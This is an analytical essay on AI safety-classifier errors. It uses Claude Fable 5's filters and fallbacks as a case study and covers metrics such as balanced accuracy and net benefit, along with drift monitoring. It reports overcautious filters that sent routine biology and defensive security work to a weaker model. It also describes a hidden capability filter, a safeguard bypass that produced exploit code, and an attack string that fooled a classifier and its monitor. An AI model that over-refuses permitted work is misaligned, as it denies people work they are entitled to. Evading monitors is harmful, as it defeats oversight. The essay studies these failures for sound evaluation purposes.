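These figures count attack methods, so nobody can convert them into a share of harmful requests missed. They're also very uncertain. With only one weakness found, the 95% confidence interval for the final cascade runs from about 0.0001 to 0.03 per 1,000 queries, which includes the measured rates of all the others.

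### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted a much higher flag rate for a more capable model. On June 9, 2026, it released the model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of security organisations with some safeguards removed, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone with new filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Another filter targeted *distillation*, the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a competitor. When a filter triggered, the system told the user and sent the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*.

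A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a fallback than when it triggers a refusal, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. This is a reason to tolerate more false alarms, and Anthropic did, saying it had tuned the filters conservatively and they would catch some harmless requests. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but most requests about biology and chemistry triggered one, whatever their purpose.

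An average over all sessions is a poor measure of how the filters affect the people they affect most. If 4% of sessions came from biologists and security analysts, and all of them fell back, the average could still be below 5%. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO, a security publication, that the system had sent routine work to Opus 4.8 during early tests, including basic forensics and responding to break-ins. CSO suggested that the filter might be recognising the topic of cybersecurity without distinguishing attack from defence.

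One expert's first tests are limited evidence, but Anthropic has confirmed that its biology filter worked roughly this way. Such a filter has a very high TPR, and its FPR over all traffic can be low because most people never ask about biology. Among biology requests alone, though, it flags nearly everything, so its TPR and FPR are both close to 100% and its balanced accuracy is close to 50%. It barely distinguishes dangerous requests from a medical student's.

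### A hidden filter with few false positives

Fable 5 launched with another filter, aimed at people using the model to develop competing AI systems. This filter limited how useful Fable's answers were without telling the user or triggering a fallback. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

Despite the low rate, within a day AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" and the company had backed down (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A user who can't see a filter can't tell a false alarm from an ordinary poor answer, so every disappointing reply becomes suspect. Users also can't report false alarms they don't recognise.

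Anthropic's explanation, which Willison also quotes, shows why a visible filter may need a stronger lean. Attackers can probe a visible filter to find its boundary, so it has to be more robust. Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release it sooner. The company said that making the filter invisible had been "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the fallbacks visible. Willison would have preferred it to drop the restriction altogether.

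### A stricter cybersecurity filter

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic played down the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026). The researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic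 did not say how many more.

According to Anthropic, the stricter filter blocked little that attackers couldn't have got elsewhere. But the response to a missed attack can also harm a company. A bypass that Anthropic considered minor had led to the loss of the service for nearly three weeks, and a loss like that would push any developer toward flagging more.

### The argument for a safety margin

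Anthropic defends the lean as a *safety margin*. It deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. One of its reasons is that good uses are hard to tell from bad ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A request about that work could look much like one from a poisoner, so any threshold that catches nearly all poisoners will also catch some pharmacologists.

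Anthropic also argues that misuse of biology could be catastrophic, which justifies many false alarms for each miss avoided, as in the earlier calculations. It says that without such broad filters it would have had to delay Fable's general release by weeks or months. The margin therefore gave most users early access but disadvantaged a minority.

The margin also helps against jailbreaks, many of which make a request look only slightly less harmful than it is. If the threshold is close to the harmful requests, a small disguise is enough to get one through. With a wide margin, the same disguise may only let through a request that was probably harmless anyway.

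An example with the two normal curves shows roughly what each widening of the margin achieves. Suppose d′ is 4, 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a disguise lowers a harmful request's score by 1. These numbers are invented because Anthropic has not published the score distributions.

| FPR | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught, undisguised | Harmful requests caught, disguised |
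|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 92 | 66 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 99 | 91 |
| 44% | 440,000 | more than 99.9 | 99.8 |

Raising the FPR from 0.5% to 5% catches about 7 more of the undisguised requests, with about 6,600 extra false alarms for each. It catches about 25 more of the disguised ones, with about 1,800 extra false alarms for each. The margin is therefore much more worthwhile against people trying to evade the classifier. A test on undisguised requests would undervalue it, because disguise changes what the harmful cases look like as well as how many there are, and label shift accounts only for the change in number.

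As the margin widens, each additional harmful request caught brings more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 44% adds 390,000 false alarms and catches less than one more undisguised request. For disguised requests, the increase adds about 46,000 false alarms for each additional one caught. So Anthropic's argument supports having a margin but does not establish how wide it should be.

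Critics mostly objected to who was harmed by the false alarms. Lee gave examples of defensive work, where a weaker answer could leave a system exposed for longer. A false alarm there may reduce safety as well as convenience, so treating false alarms only as an annoyance will lead to too wide a margin. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. His company benefits when customers spread their requests across models, but Anthropic had also expected the false positives to frustrate users.

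### Narrower filters from August to November

Anthropic reduced the lean in steps after the launch.

| Update | Reported change | Other changes at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Biology filter, August 7 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing | New rules that exempt more harmless uses |
| Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Permission to look for software vulnerabilities |
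| Fable 5.2, November 9 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests | A new model |

For the August update, Anthropic rewrote its biology rules with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology became much less likely to trigger a fallback to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered one. If the new classifier caught everything dangerous that the old one did, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests were unnecessary.

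That condition is hard to check because Anthropic did not give the classifier's miss rate before or after retraining. It said only that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Fallbacks could have dropped because the classifier got better at telling the two kinds of request apart, or because Anthropic moved the boundary and accepted more risk. Retraining under new rules could easily have done some of each.

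The figure for Fable 5.1 partly reflects a new definition of harm. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users could now look for vulnerabilities in software, though not write code to exploit them. The filter was therefore meant to allow requests to find vulnerabilities, which it had previously been meant to flag. This change in what counts as harmful, known as concept shift, lowers the flag rate even if the classifier is no more accurate. The company describes the same change as 60% fewer false positives in one place and 60% fewer interventions in another. The two reductions would be equal only if correct flags fell by the same proportion or were too rare to affect the total.

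Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic said Fable 5.2's safeguards were as strong as the previous model's. If so, and if the mix of requests and the definition of harm stayed the same, the 55% reduction means the safeguards became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

The filters also affect how capable the models appear. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic scored Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 zero on every task where a safeguard intervened. On most other benchmarks, an Opus model took over when a safeguard intervened and finished the task. Anthropic expects that this lowered the published scores.

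Someone has to read flagged requests to find false positives in live use. Anthropic said at launch that it would keep all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly for this purpose. Starting with Fable 5.1, it let eligible business customers use the model without retention while it prepared a system that stores the data on the customer's own servers, where the customer will do any human review by default. This protects privacy, but it may leave Anthropic with fewer flagged requests from the professional users whose work triggers the filters most often.

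For those users, Anthropic offers different thresholds. Organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model as Fable with fewer restrictions in their field. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces that the company has expanded both application programmes. Vetting should lower the base rate of harmful requests in the group, and false alarms harm these users more than they harm the public. Both are reasons for a higher threshold. But the vetting is itself a classifier. It can reject honest applicants, and a malicious applicant who passes will face a weaker filter on every later request.

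## Measurements that reveal a lean

Anthropic counted flags in live traffic to learn how often its filters interrupted people. Before release, most developers have only a labelled test set, and whether they notice a lean depends on what they calculate from it. They usually calculate accuracy. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) reviews papers from three 2024 conferences and finds that accuracy was used in more than half of those at ICML, a machine learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness in computing. AUC was the next most common measure, and few papers used scores that measure whether a model's probabilities are right.

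Critics of plain accuracy disagree about what should replace it. Researchers at Meta recommend balanced accuracy for choosing AI judges. Some medical statisticians and machine-learning researchers reject any measure that fixes the relative weight of the two errors without regard to who will use the system.

### The case for balanced accuracy

The Meta paper *Balanced Accuracy* sets three requirements for any metric used to score judges that compare models: it should stay the same when the class mix of the labelled set changes, not depend on which class the developer calls positive, and count errors on both classes. Precision and F1 fail the first two, and F1 also ignores true negatives. Youden's J (TPR + TNR − 1) and balanced accuracy meet all three and rank judges identically.

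The strongest argument for J is that a constant lean drops out when a developer compares two models. The formula for the flag rate shows why. If a share x of a model's responses break a rule, the judge will flag a share

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x) = FPR + J · x.

For two models with true rates x₁ and x₂, the FPR appears in both flag rates, and subtraction removes it:

y₂ − y₁ = J · (x₂ − x₁).

A low J shrinks the measured gap. If a judge has a J of 0.2, a true gap of 5 points is measured as 1 point, which is hard to distinguish from random variation.

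The paper supports this with 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, each of which ranked five models by how often the models broke a rule. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models most accurately in 75% of these choices, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. But the simulation drew each judge's TPR and FPR independently from the whole range between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing, and avoiding those is easier than choosing between two decent judges.

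As the comparison of the 99/81 and 81/99 classifiers showed, J leaves out the noise that false alarms add. This problem affects one of the paper's examples, in which one judge catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of other responses, while another catches 20% and wrongly flags none. The paper calls the first judge better because its J is 0.225 and the other's is 0.20. But if about 20% of responses break the rule, as in the example, the first judge needs about a third more responses to measure a gap between two models with the same precision. If 1% do, it needs about ten times as many. The first judge is the better choice only when more than about 62% of responses are violations.

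### When the lean differs between models

The subtraction works only if the judge has the same error rates on both models. *Balanced Accuracy* states this as a limitation and notes that judges may favour answers from their own model family.

When violations are rare, even a small difference in the judge's false positive rate (FPR) between two models can outweigh the true difference in how often they break a rule. Suppose that both models break the rule in 0.1% of responses, but one writes more about chemistry, and the judge's FPR is 1.5% on its responses and 1% on the other's. The measured violation rates of these two equally safe models will differ by about half a percentage point, which is five times the true violation rate.

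Fiedler found such differences when testing two judges on exam answers, and recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. In Fiedler's simulations, applying the same correction to a model with a J of 0.3 and one with a J of 0.6 made the comparison less accurate than applying no correction.

However, the difference in J can miss a change in lean. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% on one model, and a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 6% on another. Its J is 0.79 on both. If both models break the rule 1% of the time, the judge flags 1.8% of the first model's responses and 6.8% of the second's. Fiedler says that a difference near zero is necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction. An evaluator should also compare the two FPRs.

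High agreement with human raters does not rule this problem out. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that used a judge's raw scores to test for a difference between two groups that did not really differ. With ratings from 1 to 5, spurious differences were most common when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call almost perfect. With yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it. An agreement figure pools all the responses, so it can be high even if the judge is more lenient toward one group.

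Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a random sample of human labels to estimate the judge's average error and corrects the comparison for it. The paper's accompanying software requires at least 15 labels, a minimum that is far too low for rare violations. If one response in a thousand contains a violation, even a random sample of 100 responses would include no violations about 90% of the time, so the labels would show almost nothing about what the judge misses.

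### The clinical objection

Flores and colleagues start from a doctor who has to decide about one patient. They make three demands of an evaluation:

- It should account for known label shift, since developers often train and test medical models on more balanced data than a clinic will see.
- It should weigh errors by their costs.
- It should reward calibrated probabilities, so that a doctor can adjust a decision when the costs or the base rate change.

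Plain accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, and it carries over to real use only if the test's base rate holds there. AUC covers every threshold, but it depends only on the order of the scores. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the test's base rate, but it still weights the two errors in a ratio that nobody chose.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. In a test on 894 women, 49% had a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds for extensive surgery that ranged from 5% to 40%. A common choice is 10%, which accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated. For a calibrated model, maximising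 J puts the threshold at the base rate, which is 49% here. A woman with a 45% chance of cancer would therefore get the conservative operation, although her risk is above every threshold that the clinicians considered reasonable.

The alternative that Flores and colleagues propose is built on *net benefit*. In its usual form, net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive weighted by its cost relative to a miss. Their score averages a version of this over a range of base rates:

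1. Choose the lowest and highest plausible base rates, and fix the cost ratio.
2. For each base rate in the range, correct the scores with the prior-odds formula and say yes to every case above the cutoff that the costs imply.
3. Calculate the net benefit of those decisions.
4. Average the results, giving equal weight to equal steps in log-odds. In a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half of the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000.

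In practice, one formula replaces the repeated calculations. It *clips* the scores, moving any score outside the relevant range to the nearest edge. For the moderation team with the 100-to-1 weighting of errors and that range of base rates, the relevant scores run from about 0.50 to 0.99 on the balanced scale. If a harmful message should score 0.9999 but gets 0.999, the difference doesn't matter, because the team would flag the message either way. If the message should score 0.9 but gets 0.3, the team misses it at every base rate in the range, and the overall score falls.

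Flores and colleagues tried this approach on predictions of which hospital patients would die. The AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the predictions for African American patients were badly calibrated. When the two groups had equal death rates, decisions based on the predictions were also less accurate for African American patients. The public data included too few African American patients for a firm conclusion, but the example shows how a model can rank the patients in a group well while systematically misstating their risk.

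The method requires credible limits for the base rate, which are hard to set if harm is rare and mostly hidden. The researchers also fix the cost ratio, because letting it vary makes the formula much harder to use, and they warn that estimates can be unstable when the costs are very unequal. The result is again a single number, so a low score doesn't show whether the system flags too much or too little.

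### Comparing systems and acting on single cases

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to because they concern different uses. When a developer compares two models, nobody acts on an individual verdict. False alarms only add to each model's count, and equal numbers for the two models can cancel out. There is no harm per case to weigh, so J is a sensible first measure of how well the judge preserves the gap between the models. But when a filter blocks a message or a surgeon operates, each false alarm affects a particular person, and no other error compensates for it.

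*Balanced Accuracy* partly accepts this distinction. It acknowledges that a judge with a higher score may still have lower precision or more false positives, and that safety teams may care most about catching violations, so it recommends also inspecting both error rates. It advises developers to set a judge's threshold where J is highest. That is reasonable for comparisons if the flag rates are not too noisy, but developers who later use the same judge as a filter should choose the threshold again. Developers who report only one model's violation rate have no second flag rate to subtract, so they need the correction that Lee and colleagues use.

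### What common measures show about a lean

The three classifiers from the earlier examples all have a balanced accuracy of 90%. The next table compares them on other measures. Live traffic again has 1,000 harmful messages in a million, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The AUC figures assume the two normal curves.

| Measure | 90 / 90 | 99 / 81 | 81 / 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR − TNR | 0 | +18 points | −18 points |
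| AUC | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| F1 on a balanced test | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| F1 in live traffic | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Net benefit per million, balanced test | 449,500 | 494,050 | 404,950 |
| Net benefit per million, live traffic | −99 | −908 | +710 |

Accuracy, as shown earlier, hides a lean on a balanced test and rewards a lean toward the more common answer in live traffic.

The classifier that flags too much has a slightly higher F1 on the balanced test but the lowest F1 in live traffic. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues review, F1 is the only one that fails both of their criteria. A wrong set of probabilities can get a better F1 than the right one, and F1 mixes statistical performance with usefulness without any explicit weighting of the harm from each kind of error.

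AUC can't reveal a lean because it doesn't involve a threshold. Two classifiers with opposite leans have the same AUC in the table. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although the model would then advise against extensive surgery for every woman. They still defend AUC as a measure of discrimination, even when positives are rare. AUC is most helpful when reported with the error rates. If a detector has a high AUC and a low balanced accuracy, its scores separate the two classes better than its decisions do, and moving the threshold will probably help.

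Precision at the live base rate shows how much work a lean toward flagging will create for reviewers, but it doesn't reveal a lean toward letting messages through. If a million messages included 1,000 threats, a detector that flagged only the ten most blatant ones could have a precision of 100% and miss the other 990.

Expected cost, or net benefit, comes closest to measuring harm, but it has to use the live base rate. On the balanced test in the table, the 99/81 classifier has the highest net benefit. In live traffic it has the lowest, and it does more harm than having no detector. A team that takes the class mix from the test set can therefore choose the worst of the three classifiers, even if it sets its error costs carefully.

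Van Calster and colleagues also describe comparing a model's average predicted probability with the actual share of positives, as Iqbal and colleagues did with implicit priors. This check uses the model's scores, not its decisions, so it will miss a lean caused by a badly chosen threshold.

TPR − TNR is the only one of these measures that shows both whether the decisions lean and in which direction. If an evaluator reports TPR and TNR separately, readers can use their own base rate and costs to calculate every other figure in the table except AUC.

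### How many harmless cases a test needs

A balanced test set does no harm if it is very large, the evaluator reports both error rates, and those rates stay the same in use, because anyone can then work out the results for any base rate. In a test set of ordinary size, the estimate of the false positive rate is too rough for that calculation.

Suppose that a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless cases. If its true FPR is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest FPR that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

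f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Harmless cases with no false alarms | 95% upper bound on FPR | False alarms possible per million harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 500 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A perfect result on 100 harmless cases is therefore consistent with 30,000 false alarms in a million. Showing that the FPR is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, or about 9,500 with one. To have a good chance of passing, the detector needs a true FPR below 0.05%. At exactly 0.05%, it would get through 6,000 cases without a false alarm only 5% of the time, compared with about 55% of the time at 0.01%.

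Even 1,000 harmless cases leave a lot of uncertainty about the false-positive rate. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested ten language models as safety monitors on 1,000 harmless prompts, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of them. Leong gives an upper bound of 0.37%, slightly above the 0.3% from the rule of three, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. If one message in a thousand were harmful and such a monitor caught 90% of the harmful ones, its precision could be anywhere from about 20% to 100%.

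Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for rates from small samples and warns against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 cases. The bootstrap draws repeated samples from the test results. If a detector makes no mistakes on the test, every resample also contains none, so the interval for its error rate runs from zero to zero.

In a realistic example from *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to detect toxic text. They chose the threshold for each that gave the highest J on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records, and reported performance on the same 200 records. The counts below are calculated from their published precision and recall, and are shown with Wilson intervals.

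| Classifier | Harmful caught, of 100 | Harmless flagged, of 100 | 95% interval for FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| BERT | 86 | 6 | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 25 | 17.5% to 34.3% |

The Llama classifier has a balanced accuracy of 98.5%. In a million messages with 1,000 harmful ones, the interval for its false positive rate corresponds to between about 10,000 and 85,000 false alarms. If it caught every harmful message, its precision would be between about 1% and 9%. The true figures could easily be worse, because choosing a threshold on the same records used to test it makes the results look better than they are.

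The perfect TPR is also uncertain, because by the rule of three, finding no misses in 100 harmful records is consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%. Kezins and colleagues had another 10,000 harmful records, which they used for the main purpose of their paper, proving mathematically whether a classifier catches everything in a region of similar harmful inputs. Each of the three classifiers scored some of these records at 0.07 or less, far below its threshold. The researchers had only 100 harmless records in total, so they could not look for rare false alarms in the same way.

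Another reason to fill a test mostly with harmless cases is that a balanced test with 6,000 of them would also need 6,000 harmful cases, although 200 harmful cases are enough to measure a true positive rate of 90% to within about four points.

When harm is rare, estimating the false positive rate takes little labeling. An evaluator can run the detector on 6,000 random messages from live traffic and read only the ones it flags, since an unflagged message can't be a false positive. Nearly all of the 6,000 are harmless, so the false positive rate is roughly the number of harmless messages flagged divided by 6,000. A detector with a rate of 0.05% would flag about three. A shadow deployment allows the same check on more messages, but neither method shows how many harmful messages the detector misses.

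### Monitoring after release

Error rates measured before release may not last. Leong studied whether a monitor can detect a change from the classifier's scores alone, without labels. The monitor stores a reference set of scores from harmless prompts and compares it with the most recent 100 or 200 scores. For every possible threshold, it works out how much the share of scores above that threshold has changed. If the largest change exceeds a set limit, it raises an alarm. (This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, applied to a moving window.)

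Leong tested the monitor with four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, in 800 runs. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 new ones, most of them harmful. Each run also had a paired control with only harmless prompts. The monitor raised its first alarm after the switch in 91.5% of the main runs. In the other 8.5%, it had already raised an alarm before the switch, so these were not missed changes. It raised a false alarm in 5.6% of the controls. In 86.8% of the pairs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the switch in the main run and raised no alarm in the control.

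The design has one control for every run with a change, so it is a balanced test. Changes would probably be much rarer in real use. If one stretch of traffic in a thousand contained a change and the same rates held, only about 1.6% of alarms would be real. The 5.6% false alarm rate may also be too low, since Leong took the controls from the same prompts used to set the alarm limit.

A small change in the base rate would not trigger this monitor. At any threshold, the share of messages above it is FPR + J · π, the same expression as for a judge's flag rate. Under label shift, that share changes by J times the change in π. J is at most 1, so a rise from one harmful message in a thousand to one in a hundred moves the monitor's measure by no more than 0.9 percentage points. The alarm limits in two versions of the monitor that Leong compared were about 19 and 29 points. The main experiment easily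 exceeded such limits because the share of harmful prompts rose from zero to nearly 100%.

Detecting smaller increases requires a method that accumulates evidence. In a simulation, Leong's monitor reliably detected a change only when it affected about 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, which keeps a running total of small deviations, detected a 4% change after about 930 messages, but 4% is still 40 times the base rate in the million-message example. CUSUM's false alarm rate is also uncertain. On mixed harmless traffic, it raised an alarm in nearly every stream in one analysis and in 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two.

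The monitor can raise an alarm even when the base rate hasn't changed. One of the five changes hid harmful passages in long, harmless texts, but the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 prompts lost the harmful part. The monitor still reacted, evidently to the harmless text around it. When Leong mixed harmless chat, code, fiction and other sources, one classifier's false alarm rate also rose, from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. That classifier had also scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe. Leong removed those before the test, but they would be the main problem on a platform for novelists.

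The monitor can also fail to raise an alarm when the TPR falls. Leong used an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful prompt until the classifier scores it as safe. The monitor for the attacked classifier missed these prompts in 38 of 40 runs, because their scores looked like those of ordinary messages. A second classifier that the attacker has not targeted may help. Llama Guard's scores differed enough from the first classifier's to raise an alarm on 37 of 49 prompts that had got past the first classifier.

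The software around a model can also cause a lean. Some AI monitors reason at length before they answer, and a token limit can cut them off before they give a score. The software then fills in a default, which may be "safe" or "unsafe". OpenAI's o3 model needed a limit of about 46 tokens to score half of a set of simple harmless prompts, but about 117 to score half of a set of harmful prompts with attack strings. With a limit of 100 tokens, it would score nearly all the harmless prompts but give no score for about half of the attacks. If the default were "safe", a developer who tested only harmless prompts would see nothing wrong. Counting empty answers separately would expose the fault.

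When an alarm goes off or the flag rate rises, people can often find the cause by reading a few flagged messages. For example, if a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and one message in a thousand is harmful, about 8% of its flags are correct. If the number of flags doubles because more messages are harmful, about 55% will be correct. If it doubles because the detector has begun to flag more harmless messages, only about 4% will be. A random sample of 30 flags would contain about 16 harmful messages in the first case and about one in the second.
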